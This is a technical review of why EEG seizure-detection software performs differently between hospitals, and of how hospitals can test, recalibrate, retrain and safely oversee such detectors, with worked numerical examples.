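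### Electrodes and montage

The choice of reference can change how widespread a seizure looks. Suppose a seizure produces 95 microvolts at one temporal electrode and nothing at the other 18. The average of all 19 is 5 microvolts, so an average reference gives 90 at that electrode and −5 at the others. If the reference is instead an ear electrode that picks up 40 microvolts from the same seizure, the values are 55 at the temporal electrode and −40 at the others. *An Analysis of Two Common Reference Points for EEGs* (2018) notes that laboratories use many different montages and questions whether one statistical model can fit them all.

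Software can convert a recording from an ear reference to an average reference exactly if it has every electrode. It can't always convert bipolar recordings, which contain only the voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes. A well-known public collection from a Boston children's hospital is bipolar, and none of the challenge entries could run on it.

Montage is unlikely to explain the poor results in Denmark. Before any detector ran, Dan and colleagues converted the recordings to the 19 electrodes, average reference and sampling rate that the teams had been told to expect. The conversion would not have removed the amplifier's noise, the effects of its built-in filters, or differences between the patients.

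Missing electrodes are harder to correct. When Mohammadi and Zarei set two electrodes to zero, either at the back of the head or over the temples, the number of seizures the detector correctly found fell from 195 to none. But in the ten-patient run, the model produced seizure votes about as often as before, so a fault in the test software is more likely to explain the drop than the detector needing every electrode to find any seizures.

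*NOMAD-EEG* (Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas, 2026) tests a model that identifies each electrode by its position on the head and accepts any number of electrodes. The model's mean AUROC fell from 0.942 with 19 electrodes to 0.891 with five. The model performs several EEG tasks, so the loss for seizures alone may differ. The paper also cites work showing that models built to accept any montage can still lose accuracy when the electrodes change.

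Some seizures are barely visible with the standard set of 19 electrodes. Moutonnet and colleagues describe a 1982 study that added two electrodes lower on the temples in 100 patients. Of 98 epileptiform abnormalities, 43 were strongest at one of the added electrodes. A hospital that uses these electrodes may therefore label seizures that are faint in the signals a 19-electrode detector receives. This is a plausible cause of missed seizures, but the study did not test how well software detected them.

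### Artefacts

Movement, loose electrodes and nearby equipment add signals that do not come from the brain. Their effect on a detector depends on their shape. Random noise made SeizureTransformer raise fewer alarms, but loose electrodes in a few home recordings caused a large share of the false alarms from Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's detector. Chewing, or the regular movement from a ventilator, can produce a repeating wave that resembles a seizure. Noise added in software lacks this rhythm, so testing with it is a poor substitute for testing on a real ward.

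Removing artefacts would prevent only some false alarms. *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines* reports a visual review of 277 false alarms from a newborn seizure detector set to give about one false alarm an hour. Most came either from artefacts or from ordinary background activity, such as slow waves that had become more rhythmic or sharper than usual.

Seizure detection is not always harder in intensive care, even though there is more equipment there than on other wards. At Stanford's adult hospital, the model that Saab and colleagues trained only on seizure labels had an AUROC of 0.885 for intensive care patients and 0.894 for other adults, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the training data included both groups, this comparison doesn't rule out that a model trained only in an epilepsy monitoring unit would do much worse in intensive care.

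### Age, illness, drugs and seizure types

The same Stanford model did worse on patients of the children's hospital than on adults. Age may be the reason, since children's EEGs look very different from adults', but the two groups also came from different hospitals. The gap almost closed when Saab and colleagues also trained the model to recognise other EEG events, so children's recordings cannot have been inherently much harder to classify.

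Seizure length also affects detection. In Denmark, seizures found by fewer than a quarter of the detectors had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those found by more than three-quarters. A hospital whose patients have shorter seizures should expect lower sensitivity even with identical equipment. A seizure's strength, spread and change over time also seem to matter. In *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, the typical missed seizure was weak, confined to one channel and unchanging, while the typical detected one was strong, widespread and evolving.

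Other illnesses affect the false alarm rate. The Stanford model falsely marked as seizures 27% of one-minute clips that contained another abnormality. Suppose it falsely marks 5% of the remaining clips. On a ward where 10% of clips have such an abnormality, it will falsely mark about 7% of all clips. On a ward where half do, it will falsely mark 16%, even though its error rate on each kind of clip is the same.

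Drugs could plausibly explain some of the difference in performance between hospitals, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Kuruppu and colleagues point out that benzodiazepines and barbiturates change the EEG, and both are common where doctors treat seizures or sedate patients. A proper test would compare a detector's performance on the same patients before and after a dose, though the drug might also change the seizures themselves. The evidence on age, seizure length and illness is only suggestive, because it comes from observational comparisons between groups of patients who also differ in other ways.

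### Local labelling conventions

A detector's score depends on how a hospital labels seizures, even when the EEG recordings are the same. Suppose a group of patients has 40 clear seizures and 20 runs of fast periodic discharges. A detector marks 32 of the clear seizures, 15 of the runs and ten stretches of artefact. Hospital A labels the runs as seizures and hospital B does not, so the 15 marked runs count as correct detections at A and false detections at B.

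| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference seizures | 60 | 40 |
| Seizures found | 47 (78%) | 32 (80%) |
| False alarms | 10 | 25 |
| Precision | 82% | 56% |

Hospital B would report two and a half times as many false alarms from the same output. Disagreement about when a seizure starts and ends mainly affects window scores.

Alsherbini and colleagues in effect tested the influence of labels by changing only the panel of experts. Clarity's median sensitivity was 16 points lower with the smaller panels than with the full group. The panels did not represent different hospitals, though, so we can still only guess how much local conventions contribute to the gaps between hospitals.

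### Shortcut learning

A model may also learn to recognise the hospital or ward instead of the seizure. This is called shortcut learning, and it happens when an irrelevant feature correlates with the correct label in the training data.

Suppose half of a training set comes from an intensive care unit, where 30% of the windows contain seizure, and half from an outpatient clinic, where 2% do. The intensive care recordings have a faint hum from the equipment. A model that gave every window with the hum a high score and every other window a low score would have an AUROC of 0.76 on new patients from the same two places. Within either place alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. It would also fail at a hospital where the intensive care equipment was silent, or where the clinic recordings had the hum.

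A model can score well on one dataset without having learned the disease. There is some evidence of this in EEG, but not for seizures. *CRCC* (2026), on diagnosing depression, describes one site whose data from depressed patients differed so much from the rest that a model's accuracy there was inflated. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, 2026) examined three general-purpose models on resting EEG. In all 12 tests, the models' internal features varied with the identity of the person 13 to 89 times as much as random features would, and training for the clinical task strengthened the effect. If the people with a disease happen to share such personal traits in one dataset, the model can rely on those traits instead of signs of the disease.

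In a well-known study of chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia and found that a network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so identifying the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis.

Seizure detection is probably less vulnerable to shortcuts than these tasks. A person with depression has the same label throughout a recording, but a person with epilepsy goes from "no seizure" to "seizure" and back on the same amplifier, so a model can't use signs of the hospital to tell those windows apart. The risk comes from training sets that include many people with no seizures. Of the 579 patients in Temple's training set, 371 had none, so anything that distinguishes them from the other 208 could serve as a shortcut. A drop in performance at other hospitals would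 fit this explanation, but it would fit most of the other causes equally well.

### When the detector has not changed

Precision depends on how often patients have seizures:

precision = (sensitivity × seizures per day) / (sensitivity × seizures per day + false alarms per day)

If a detector finds 80% of seizures and raises ten false alarms a day at every hospital, its precision still depends on how often patients have seizures. The Danish patients had about 2.2 seizures a day, so the detector would raise 1.76 true alarms for every ten false ones, a precision of 15%. On a ward where patients average 0.2 seizures a day, its precision would be 1.6%. Seizures are far more frequent in Temple's collection, which consists largely of short recordings chosen for the events in them. Mohammadi and Zarei list 4,029 seizures in 1,476 hours, or about 66 a day.

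| Recordings | Seizures per day | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple collection | 66 | 52 | 10 | 84% | 82% |
| Danish patients | 2.2 | 1.76 | 10 | 15% | 25% |
| Ward with few seizures | 0.2 | 0.16 | 10 | 1.6% | 3% |

This detector could have an F1 score of 82% on Temple's recordings and 3% at a hospital with few seizures, even with nothing wrong with the software. Staff at that hospital would still have to check about 62 false alarms for each seizure.

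### The same AUROC with more false alarms

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new amplifier raised every window's score by 0.2, the seizure windows would still rank above the same non-seizure windows, and the AUROC would not change. But the threshold would stay the same, and many more windows would exceed it.

In *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016) tested the newborn seizure detector ANSeR on 70 babies. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 produced nine times as many false alarms. The same increase would occur if every score rose by 0.2 and the threshold stayed at 0.5. The AUROC would not change, so a hospital that had checked only the AUROC would not see the problem coming.

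AUROC can also hide differences between hospitals when the order of the scores changes. With ten-second windows, 43 false positives in a seizure-free day is a false positive rate of 0.5%. The area under the curve below that rate is at most 0.005 of the total, so nearly all of the area comes from thresholds that would produce more false positives than any ward would tolerate. One hospital could have five false positives a day and another 40, at the same sensitivity, and their AUROCs might still agree to two decimal places.

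Unstable thresholds may partly explain why the adult detectors performed differently between hospitals. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson used one threshold throughout, and their model had lower sensitivity and far fewer false alarms at Leuven than at Temple. SeizureTransformer shows the same pattern, with a sensitivity of 57% and 16.7 false alarms a day on Temple's recordings, but 37% and 1.3 in Denmark. It seems more likely that both detectors' scores dropped, so that fewer windows of any kind reached the threshold. If the detectors had only become worse at telling seizures from other activity, their false alarms would probably not have fallen so much.

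Performance may also differ because of how the recordings were chosen. *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection* (2023) reports that false alarms most often occur around seizures. Temple's recordings have so many seizures per hour that we should expect a high daily rate of false alarms there. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to plot sensitivity against false alarms at many thresholds for each hospital, using recordings chosen in the same way. If both hospitals' results lie on one curve, only the detector's scores have shifted. A lower curve at the new hospital would mean that the detector separates seizures from other activity less well there.

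### Patients left out and seizures counted differently

Results also depend on which patients researchers test. The Danish test included only patients who had at least one seizure with a visible EEG pattern during their stay. Leaving out seizure-free patients can't affect sensitivity, since they have no seizures to find, but it raises precision. If the unit had monitored another 65 patients for just as long without recording a seizure, the average would have been 1.1 seizures a day, and the example detector's precision would have been 8% instead of 15%. The false alarm rate might be lower in people without seizures, if false alarms cluster around seizures, or higher, if those people have more EEG patterns that resemble seizures.

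Excluding patients with missing electrodes can raise measured sensitivity. In Sydney, Yang and colleagues excluded 14 such patients, and the detector found 77% of the seizures in the remaining 192. If those 14 had the usual number of seizures, sensitivity would have been about 71% had the detector missed them all and 78% had it found them all. The exclusion therefore raised sensitivity by five or six points at most, too little to explain the larger gaps between studies. The effect could be greater at a hospital where electrodes come loose more often.

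A detector's score can differ between research groups even when they test it on the same recordings. SeizureTransformer's developers reported an event-level sensitivity of 71% on Temple's test set. Mohammadi and Zarei ran the released model, unaltered, on the same set and got 57%. This 14-point gap is nearly as large as the 16-point drop that Sverrisson and Guðmundsson saw between Temple and Leuven, though Mohammadi and Zarei call the differences slight. The 57% figure pools all 340 seizures, so part of the gap may come from averaging over patients in one test and not in the other. The rest may come from how each group prepared the recordings. A hospital that gets 57% on its own recordings could easily blame its amplifiers or patients for the shortfall from the published 71%, even though the same gap appeared between two tests on Temple's recordings.

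## Preparing and correcting a detector at a new hospital

A hospital that acquires a detector has to test it on its own patients, and it is safest to do so before anyone acts on an alarm. Staff first check that the software receives the right signal. They then run it without alerting clinicians, have experts read a sample of the recordings, and use the results to set the threshold before releasing it on the ward. If the detector does badly, they can adjust or retrain it.

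### Checking the signal

A detector needs the electrodes, reference, voltage units, sampling rate and filters that its developers designed it for. Staff can check this by processing the same recording with the developers' own software and through the hospital's live connection. If the scores differ, the fault lies in the conversion rather than in the patients or the model, and staff can fix it.

Two hospitals' EEG equipment can differ a lot and still give usable input. Hermans, Dereymaeker and colleagues (2026), in *Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis*, tested NeoNaid, a tool that estimates sleep stages and brain maturity from newborns' EEGs. They had developed it in Leuven, where the equipment took about 250 samples a second and the reference electrode sat at the top of the head. The equipment at the test hospital in Oxford took 2,000 samples a second, with the reference further forward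 and some electrodes in different places. NeoNaid used only five electrode pairs, all available at both hospitals. It filtered their signals to 0.25–30 Hz, reduced them to 64 samples a second and rescaled the voltages within each recording.

This common format left out four of Leuven's electrodes, two on the forehead and two at the back of the head. The loss hardly mattered for NeoNaid, which did about as well with a single electrode pair as with all five. It could matter a great deal for seizure detection, because a seizure confined to the back of the head might not show up in the remaining pairs.

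### Running the detector silently

In a silent test, the detector processes live recordings and saves its scores, but nobody treating the patients sees them. Unlike most tests on archived files, a silent test includes lost connections, loose electrodes and patients who never have a seizure. The hospital should save the score for every window, not just the alarms, so that it can try other thresholds later. It also needs a rule for telling the treating team if a reader finds an ongoing seizure.

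Experts then read a sample of the recordings, which must include EEG that the detector left unmarked. Suppose a hospital runs a detector silently, and experts check every alarm and confirm 40 seizures. They also read a random tenth of the unmarked EEG and find two that the detector missed. Those two represent about 20 in all the unmarked EEG, so the estimated sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Without scaling up the sample, the estimate would be 40 out of 42, or 95%.

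Even the correct estimate is rough, because finding two seizures in a tenth of the unmarked EEG is compatible with anything from about two to 72 in all of it. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 36% to 94%. Reading half of the unmarked EEG would narrow the interval but, at 90 minutes of reading per day of recording, would take 31 hours instead of six. To save reading time, the hospital could instead sample more heavily from stretches that scored just below the threshold, where missed seizures are most likely. It would then have to weight each stretch to account for its chance of selection, and still read some of the lowest-scoring EEG.

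The readers should see stretches of the recording that the detector marked mixed with stretches it didn't, without knowing which are which, because the marks could sway them. At least two readers should review each stretch, because experts often disagree.

### How many seizures a test needs

A detector can find every seizure in a small test and still have a sensitivity well below 100%. If it finds all *n* seizures, and the seizures are independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is the value *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 seizures, *p* is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.861. A detector that finds only 86% of seizures in the long run would still find all 20 in about 5% of such tests.

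| Seizures found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 16 of 20 | 60% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

These bounds are too high if several seizures come from the same patient, because a detector that finds one of them will probably find the others. A common correction divides the number of seizures by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of seizures per patient and ρ is the correlation between detecting one of a patient's seizures and detecting another. If 20 seizures come from four patients and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the test counts as about seven independent seizures and the lower bound falls to 64%. If ρ is 1, the test counts as only four, and the bound is 47%. We can't estimate ρ from a test in which the detector finds every seizure, so it is safer to use the number of patients as the sample size.

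A short test is also likely to produce 20 seizures from only a handful of patients. At the rate in the Danish recordings, a hospital would collect 20 seizures in about 220 hours, or three or four patients' stays. Recording 20 different patients with seizures would take about 1,340 hours. In adult intensive care, where about 18% of monitored patients have nonconvulsive seizures, a hospital would need to monitor about 112 patients to find 20 who have them. Status epilepticus is rarer still. At the rate Alsherbini and colleagues found, collecting 20 cases would take about 1,500 recordings, so most hospitals would have to pool their results with others.

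False alarms are easier to measure because there are more of them. If a detector raises 100 in ten days, the 95% interval is about 8 to 12 a day. This again assumes that the alarms are independent, but one loose electrode can cause dozens. Resampling whole patients rather than single alarms gives a more realistic interval.

### Setting the threshold

The hospital can now use the saved scores to calculate sensitivity and the false alarm rate at each threshold, and choose one that suits the intended use. It should choose the threshold using one group of patients and test it on another. Suppose it sets the threshold just below the lowest-scoring of 20 independent seizures. The detector then finds all 20 by design, but on average it will miss one in 21 later seizures, and the lower bound on its sensitivity is only 86%.

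Changing the threshold may be enough if the local scores have simply shifted up or down. If staff also see the score as a probability, the hospital needs to recalibrate it to match how often such windows really contain a seizure. A common method converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and fits two numbers to local labels:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

This can be necessary when a model was trained on equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows. On a ward where 1% of windows contain a seizure, the odds of a seizure are 99 times lower than in training. If nothing else has changed, a score of 0.9 there corresponds to a seizure probability of only about 8%. Recalibration corrects the displayed probability, but as long as *b* is positive it doesn't change how the windows are ranked, so a detector that scores chewing above a faint seizure will still do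 so afterwards.

Sometimes a different output of the same model works better. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used SPaRCNet in the epilepsy monitoring unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. It took the model's probability for lateralised periodic discharges as the seizure score, because this found more seizures than the model's seizure probability did. SPaRCNet was probably misclassifying many of the unit's seizures. The change is simple, but it could cause many false alarms in intensive care, where true periodic discharges are common.

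Goldblum and colleagues also adapted the threshold to each patient, setting it at the average score in a sliding 400-second window plus 1.2 standard deviations. The software added up how far each score exceeded the threshold and reported a seizure once the total passed 3. If the threshold is 0.2 and successive EEG segments each score 0.7, the total passes 3 at the seventh segment. The method suits patients whose EEG is always somewhat abnormal. But if a patient is already in continuous seizure when recording starts, the high scores raise the threshold, and the software may report nothing.

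Release should also be gradual. A hospital can start with one ward, keep its existing schedule of EEG review and compare the alarm rate with that in the silent test. When the supplier changes the software, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same saved recordings before switching. (Regulators also limit which changes suppliers can make without a new review.)

### Retraining on local recordings

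If no threshold gives acceptable results, the detector has to learn from local examples. Fine-tuning does this by continuing the model's training on local labels, usually in small steps because large ones can erase what the model learned earlier.

Goldblum and colleagues guarded against this by changing only some of the network's layers and penalising answers that departed from the original model's. In one simulation, the software chose the ten 90-second segments it was least certain about each day and trained on labels for them, using the staff's existing marks in place of new expert labels. With these 15 minutes of labelled EEG a day, the median false alarm rate fell by 86.6% and the F1 score more than tripled, rising by 0.185. The test statistics suggest that only six patients contributed to these figures.

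Each of those models served one patient for a few days. Fine-tuning a model for a whole hospital requires labels from many patients, because a model trained on only a few may learn their peculiarities. For example, when Sverrisson and Guðmundsson added the small Siena collection, their model's false alarms got worse. The hospital must also keep some patients out of the training set to test the new model on.

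Hospitals with too few recorded seizures to train a detector alone can train one together without pooling their recordings, which is called federated training. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the changed weights to a central server. The server averages them, usually letting hospitals with more data count for more, and sends the result back for another round. If a weight is 0.30 at a hospital with 300 hours of EEG and 0.50 at one with 100 hours, averaging in proportion to hours gives 0.35.

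Federated training keeps recordings at each hospital, but the model's weights can still reveal something about them, so hospitals may need further privacy measures. Averaging the weights also doesn't resolve differences in labelling. If one hospital labels fast periodic discharges as seizures and another doesn't, the shared model learns a compromise that may suit neither. The detectors tested in Sydney and Denmark were trained mainly on public collections, so those tests give no evidence on whether federated training helps. A fair test would use recordings from a hospital that took no part in the training.

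### Foundation models

EEG foundation models are meant to reduce the number of local labels a hospital needs. Developers first train a large network on unlabelled recordings, typically by hiding parts of the signal and training the network to fill them in. They then use labelled examples to train a classifier on top. This second step is called linear probing if they leave the network unchanged and fine-tuning if they update it too.

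Many of these models can't accept every hospital's montage, and a model that accepts a montage may still perform poorly with it. In the comparison by Helwan and colleagues, LaBraM and EEGPT accept only electrodes on a fixed list, and BIOT accepts at most 18 channels. REVE, LUNA and NOMAD-EEG use each electrode's position, so they accept any set of electrodes. NOMAD-EEG treats a bipolar channel as a point midway between its two electrodes.

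There is little evidence from new hospitals. Helwan and colleagues pretrained NOMAD-EEG on 147 hours of Temple recordings and report that it beat seven other foundation models at seizure detection on the Siena recordings, with a macro F1 score of 0.622. None of the pretraining data came from Siena, but the test was a linear probe, so the classifier was trained on labelled Siena recordings. The result suggests that what the network learned from the Temple recordings is useful in Siena once local labels are available, but it does not show how well the model would work there without them.

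The macro F1 score is also less impressive than it looks, because it averages the F1 scores for seizure and non-seizure windows, and the non-seizure score is usually high when seizures are rare. If the non-seizure score was 0.99, the seizure score was only about 0.25. NOMAD-EEG also had an AUROC of 0.999 on a dataset from Bonn, but that dataset consists of short single-channel clips, which are much easier to classify than continuous recordings from a ward.

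It is also unclear whether larger models will do better. Helwan and colleagues trained a version 5.6 times as large on 47 times as much data, and it was not significantly better on any of their benchmarks. Kuruppu and colleagues reviewed ten models published up to September 2024 and concluded that nobody had adequately tested them beyond the common public datasets. A hospital considering a foundation model should compare it with an ordinary detector on the same local recordings, after giving both the same local labels.

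### Learning from reviewers' corrections

Once a detector is in use, the experts who check its alarms produce new labels every day, marking accepted alarms as seizures and rejected ones as something else. These labels can be used as training data, but they include no examples of the seizures that the detector missed.

Suppose a hospital's patients have 100 seizures of two kinds. The reviewers accept every real seizure the detector marks, and the hospital treats all unmarked EEG as seizure-free.

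| Kind of seizure | Total | Marked and accepted | Missed, so labelled "no seizure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rhythmic | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Short and faint | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The next model trains on 18 short, faint seizures labelled as normal EEG and only two labelled as seizures, so it will probably stop marking such seizures. Reviewers would then see fewer doubtful alarms and might accept a larger share of the alarms, which would make the detector look better in the hospital's own figures. Leaving unmarked EEG out of the training set avoids teaching the model this error but adds no new examples of faint seizures.

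Experts can address this by continuing to read a random sample of unmarked EEG. If they read a fraction *f* of it, the chance of finding at least one of *m* missed seizures is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. With 23 missed seizures, as in the example, reading 5% gives a 69% chance and reading 10% gives a 91% chance. One seizure is not much to train on, but finding it would alert the hospital to the problem, and the examples add up over months. The chance is lower if most of the missed seizures come from one patient, because the sample may not include that patient.

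Other sources can help find missed seizures, but they also have limits. A second detector may miss the same seizures as the first, since four different methods failed on the same 15 patients in Denmark. Patients can report seizures, but they are unaware of many. UPI's *Researchers recommend scalp implants for epilepsy tracking* (2025) describes diaries kept by the 10 people who had electrodes under the skin for 15 months. These patients recorded only 48% of the seizures found in their EEG, and 27% of their diary entries matched no seizure.

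Reviewers can be wrong too. In the Sydney pilot, retraining on a single reviewer's decisions would have trained the model to treat the ten false seizures that the panel rejected as real. Hospitals should have a second expert check at least the disputed alarms before retraining the model on them.

### The Pennsylvania pilot

Goldblum and colleagues tried getting the corrections from patients. They enrolled 13 adults in the epilepsy monitoring unit for a median of 4.85 days. Eleven had scalp electrodes and two had electrodes inside the skull. When the detector flagged a seizure with high confidence, a phone app prompted the patient to say whether the detection was correct. Of 58 such alerts, patients confirmed nine, rejected 22, were unsure of ten and left the rest unanswered.

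Before any retraining, the detectors had a median sensitivity of 83% and raised 0.58 false alarms an hour, or about 14 a day. The researchers then simulated retraining each patient's model every three hours and tested each new version on that patient's later recordings. They did this with two sets of labels, one from the button that patients in the unit press when they feel a seizure and the other from replies in the app, which the researchers added partway through the study.

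| | Button presses | Replies in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13 | 6 |
| Share of seizures labelled (median) | 100% | 0% |
| Share of labels that were correct (median) | 50% | 100% |
| Change in false alarms over the stay | −77.3% | −76.3% |
| Change in F1 score over the stay | +66.2% (0.109) | +190.3% (0.131) |

False alarms fell after retraining, while sensitivity stayed about the same. With the app replies, however, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.078). For safety, the researchers kept the original models running throughout and tested the retrained ones afterwards on the saved recordings, so no patient had fewer false alarms from the retraining.

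The app labels had a median sensitivity of zero, so at least half of the six patients had not confirmed any of their seizures. False alarms fell by about as much as with the button, which suggests that the models learned mostly from non-seizure examples. A higher threshold would also have cut false alarms, so comparing it with retraining at the same sensitivity would show how much the retraining contributed.

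The study also had the one-sided feedback problem. The researchers left out alerts that patients didn't answer but labelled all other unconfirmed EEG as non-seizure, including any seizure that both the patient and the detector had missed. Sensitivity didn't fall, possibly because the training steps were small and training penalized departures from the original model. The same labels could do more harm over months of retraining.

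One safeguard also had a drawback. The software skipped retraining if the model's AUROC against the patient's labels was below 0.5, on the assumption that the labels were probably wrong. If the labels were right and the model was badly wrong, this rule would discard the correction when retraining was most needed. For a quarter of the patients, the original detector found 35% of seizures or fewer, and these patients needed better sensitivity more than fewer false alarms.

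The approach depends on patients who can use a phone and remember what happened. The study excluded people whose cognitive impairment would have prevented them from taking part, and the app sent no alerts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. In intensive care or a newborn unit, staff would have to make the corrections.

### Declining to score a recording

Software can also decline to score EEG that it is likely to get wrong. NeoNaid does this for sleep stages and brain age, which it estimates from 30-second segments. It makes three checks on each segment:

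- **Artefact.** It rejects the segment if more than half of the samples look like noise.
- **Unfamiliar signal.** It compares nine measures of each channel's frequency content with the training data, using a method called an isolation forest. The method splits the data at random, over and over, and treats a channel as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. NeoNaid ignores unusual channels and flags the segment if they make up more than half.
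- **Uncertainty.** The model gives each channel a weight that reflects how informative it seems. If even the highest weight is very low, NeoNaid flags the segment.

Hermans and colleagues compared results on new recordings from Leuven and Oxford.

| Median per recording | Leuven (33 recordings) | Oxford (38 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Segments rejected for brain age | 21.5% | 16.1% |
| Segments rejected for sleep staging | 2.0% | 2.4% |
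| Error in brain age | 0.50 weeks | 0.55 weeks |
| Agreement with experts on quiet sleep (kappa) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Artefact caused most of the rejections. NeoNaid classed only 2.4% of Oxford's brain-age segments as unfamiliar, compared with 1.1% of Leuven's, which is consistent with its similar accuracy at the two hospitals. The checks barely changed the typical error in brain age, but they made very large errors less likely, especially in short recordings. Despite the checks, large artefacts in one Oxford recording led NeoNaid to score the baby's only period of quiet sleep as wakefulness.

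This approach is harder to apply to seizure detection. NeoNaid reports one brain age per recording, the median over all the segments it accepts, so it can discard a fifth of them and lose very little. A seizure detector that discarded segments in the same way might miss the patient's only seizure. The checks could reject a seizure because convulsions produce heavy muscle artefact, or because the training data contained few seizures like it. Hermans and colleagues tested only babies without major neurological abnormalities, so their results don't show how often the checks would reject a seizure.

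Evaluations of a detector also have to count the parts of a recording it does not score. Suppose a detector leaves 20% of a recording unscored and finds 80% of the seizures in the rest. If seizures are equally likely in both parts, its sensitivity over the whole recording is 64%. The display should therefore show unscored time as unmonitored, so that staff know to fix the electrodes or have an expert read that part.

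## Safety responsibilities when performance varies by hospital

After local testing, a hospital knows roughly how often its detector makes mistakes. The hospital still has to decide who will catch each mistake before it harms a patient, and make sure that person has the information they need.

### A missed seizure behind a quiet display

Suppose a drowsy patient in intensive care is wearing a ten-electrode headband and having nonconvulsive seizures near the top of the head, where the headband has no electrodes. The software reports a seizure burden of zero, and the doctor attributes the drowsiness to an infection, although someone could catch the error at every step.

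| What happens | Who could catch it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The electrodes pick up little of the seizure | Nurse or EEG technologist | Signal quality for each electrode, and a warning about areas the headband doesn't cover |
| The scores stay below the threshold | Manufacturer and hospital testing team, before release | Sensitivity for similar patients with the same electrodes and threshold |
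| The display shows zero | Bedside nurse | Training that zero means "none detected", and the share of the recording that the software scored |
| The doctor blames an infection | Treating doctor | An estimate of how likely seizures still are after a quiet result |
| Nobody asks for a full reading | Neurologist | The whole EEG, the patient's history and time to read |
| The patient leaves without a diagnosis | Staff who audit the detector | Expert readings of EEG that the detector left unmarked |

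The chance that a quiet display is wrong depends heavily on how likely the patient was to have seizures. In the six-hospital test of Clarity, according to AJMC, the software detected no seizures in 179 of 353 recordings. Experts found seizures in two of the 179, both shorter than 30 seconds, so a quiet display was wrong about 1% of the time. But only 17 of the 353 recordings contained seizures. If the software performed equally well in a group where 18% of patients had seizures, as in the pooled data on critically ill adults, about 5% of quiet displays would be wrong. If the doctor already thought seizures 40% likely, the figure would be 13%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two recordings with missed seizures.

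When the AI misses a seizure, no alert prompts anyone to look for it, so the patient's condition or a fixed schedule has to prompt a full reading.

### A false alert and an unnecessary drug

Suppose a patient with liver failure has rhythmic slow waves on the EEG, and the software counts them as seizure activity. At two in the morning, the seizure burden it reports passes 90%. The nurse calls a junior doctor, who gives a sedating antiseizure drug.

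| What happens | Who could catch it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes slow waves for a seizure | Technologist, if one is on duty | The raw EEG |
| The alert reaches the bedside | Nurse | The share of such alerts that have been right on this ward, and a look at whether the patient is chewing or moving |
| The doctor considers a drug | Neurologist on call | Remote access to the live EEG, the drug chart and the examination findings |
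| The drug makes the patient drowsier | Treating doctor | Dose times displayed beside the EEG, and an expert reading before a second dose |
| "Seizures" goes into the notes, and the patient goes home on medication | Neurologist who writes the final report | A record linking the alert, the dose and the expert's reading |

The error becomes harder to see once the patient has had the drug, because a benzodiazepine can suppress rhythms that were never seizures. The reported seizure burden may then fall, making the treatment seem to have worked. If the burden stays high and the patient is drowsier, staff may conclude that the seizures are resistant and give more of the drug. The expert reading is therefore most useful before the first dose, although waiting for it delays treatment if the patient is in status epilepticus.

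An expert reviewer may not be able to tell whether an AI alert is correct. In the six-hospital test, 21 of the 24 false alerts for status epilepticus came from recordings with highly epileptiform patterns, which a neurologist could not quickly rule out. Measured against the majority judgment, the four reviewers' sensitivity for status epilepticus ranged from 20% to 89%, and each reviewer misclassified at least one case.

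### Does human review make a detector safe?

FDA includes human review in its descriptions of these products. Its *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) page defines this category as software whose output is all "subject to verification by qualified user". When FDA (2025) cleared Persyst 15, it added that the software's notifications cannot replace a trained expert watching the EEG in real time, a condition it had already attached to Ceribell's detector.

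The condition is sensible, but it depends on the hospital having such an expert. Suppose a neurologist is available for 60% of alerts, reads the EEG before treatment in 80% of those cases, and recognises 90% of the false alerts they review. Review would then prevent 43% of the possible unnecessary treatments (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). It would not catch missed seizures, because they raise no alert.

Time pressure also weakens human review. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that automation bias increases in urgent situations because staff have too little time to consider other information.

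The hospitals that most want automation often have the fewest experts. The small Virginia hospital that Sheikh and colleagues studied had no neurologist, and *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes severe shortages of neurologists and EEG services in many low- and middle-income countries. Remote reading can fill part of the gap. In KALW's *Can a new spin on old tech unlock access to neurological care?*, Ed Amorim, who directs the epilepsy service at Zuckerberg San Francisco General, describes small hospitals that use portable EEG and upload the recordings for automated analysis and an expert's review. The article gives no waiting times for these reviews, which matter because a review that arrives the next morning can't prevent a drug dose given overnight. A remote expert also can't see a seizure that the headband failed to record.

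### When imperfect detection beats a late reading

The usual reply is that these hospitals already lack expert reading. If a seizure would otherwise go unnoticed until morning, or until the patient is transferred to another hospital, a detector that finds most seizures straight away could be a large improvement.

That is plausible, but it depends on what staff do with the false alerts. If a hospital without a neurologist treated every patient with an alert, and Clarity performed as it did in Alsherbini and colleagues' recordings, the hospital would treat about five patients without status epilepticus for each one who had it, though a neurologist might have chosen to treat some of those five anyway. Whether that is better than late treatment depends on how much a patient with status epilepticus gains from earlier drugs and how much the other five lose from sedation, neither of which is well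 measured.

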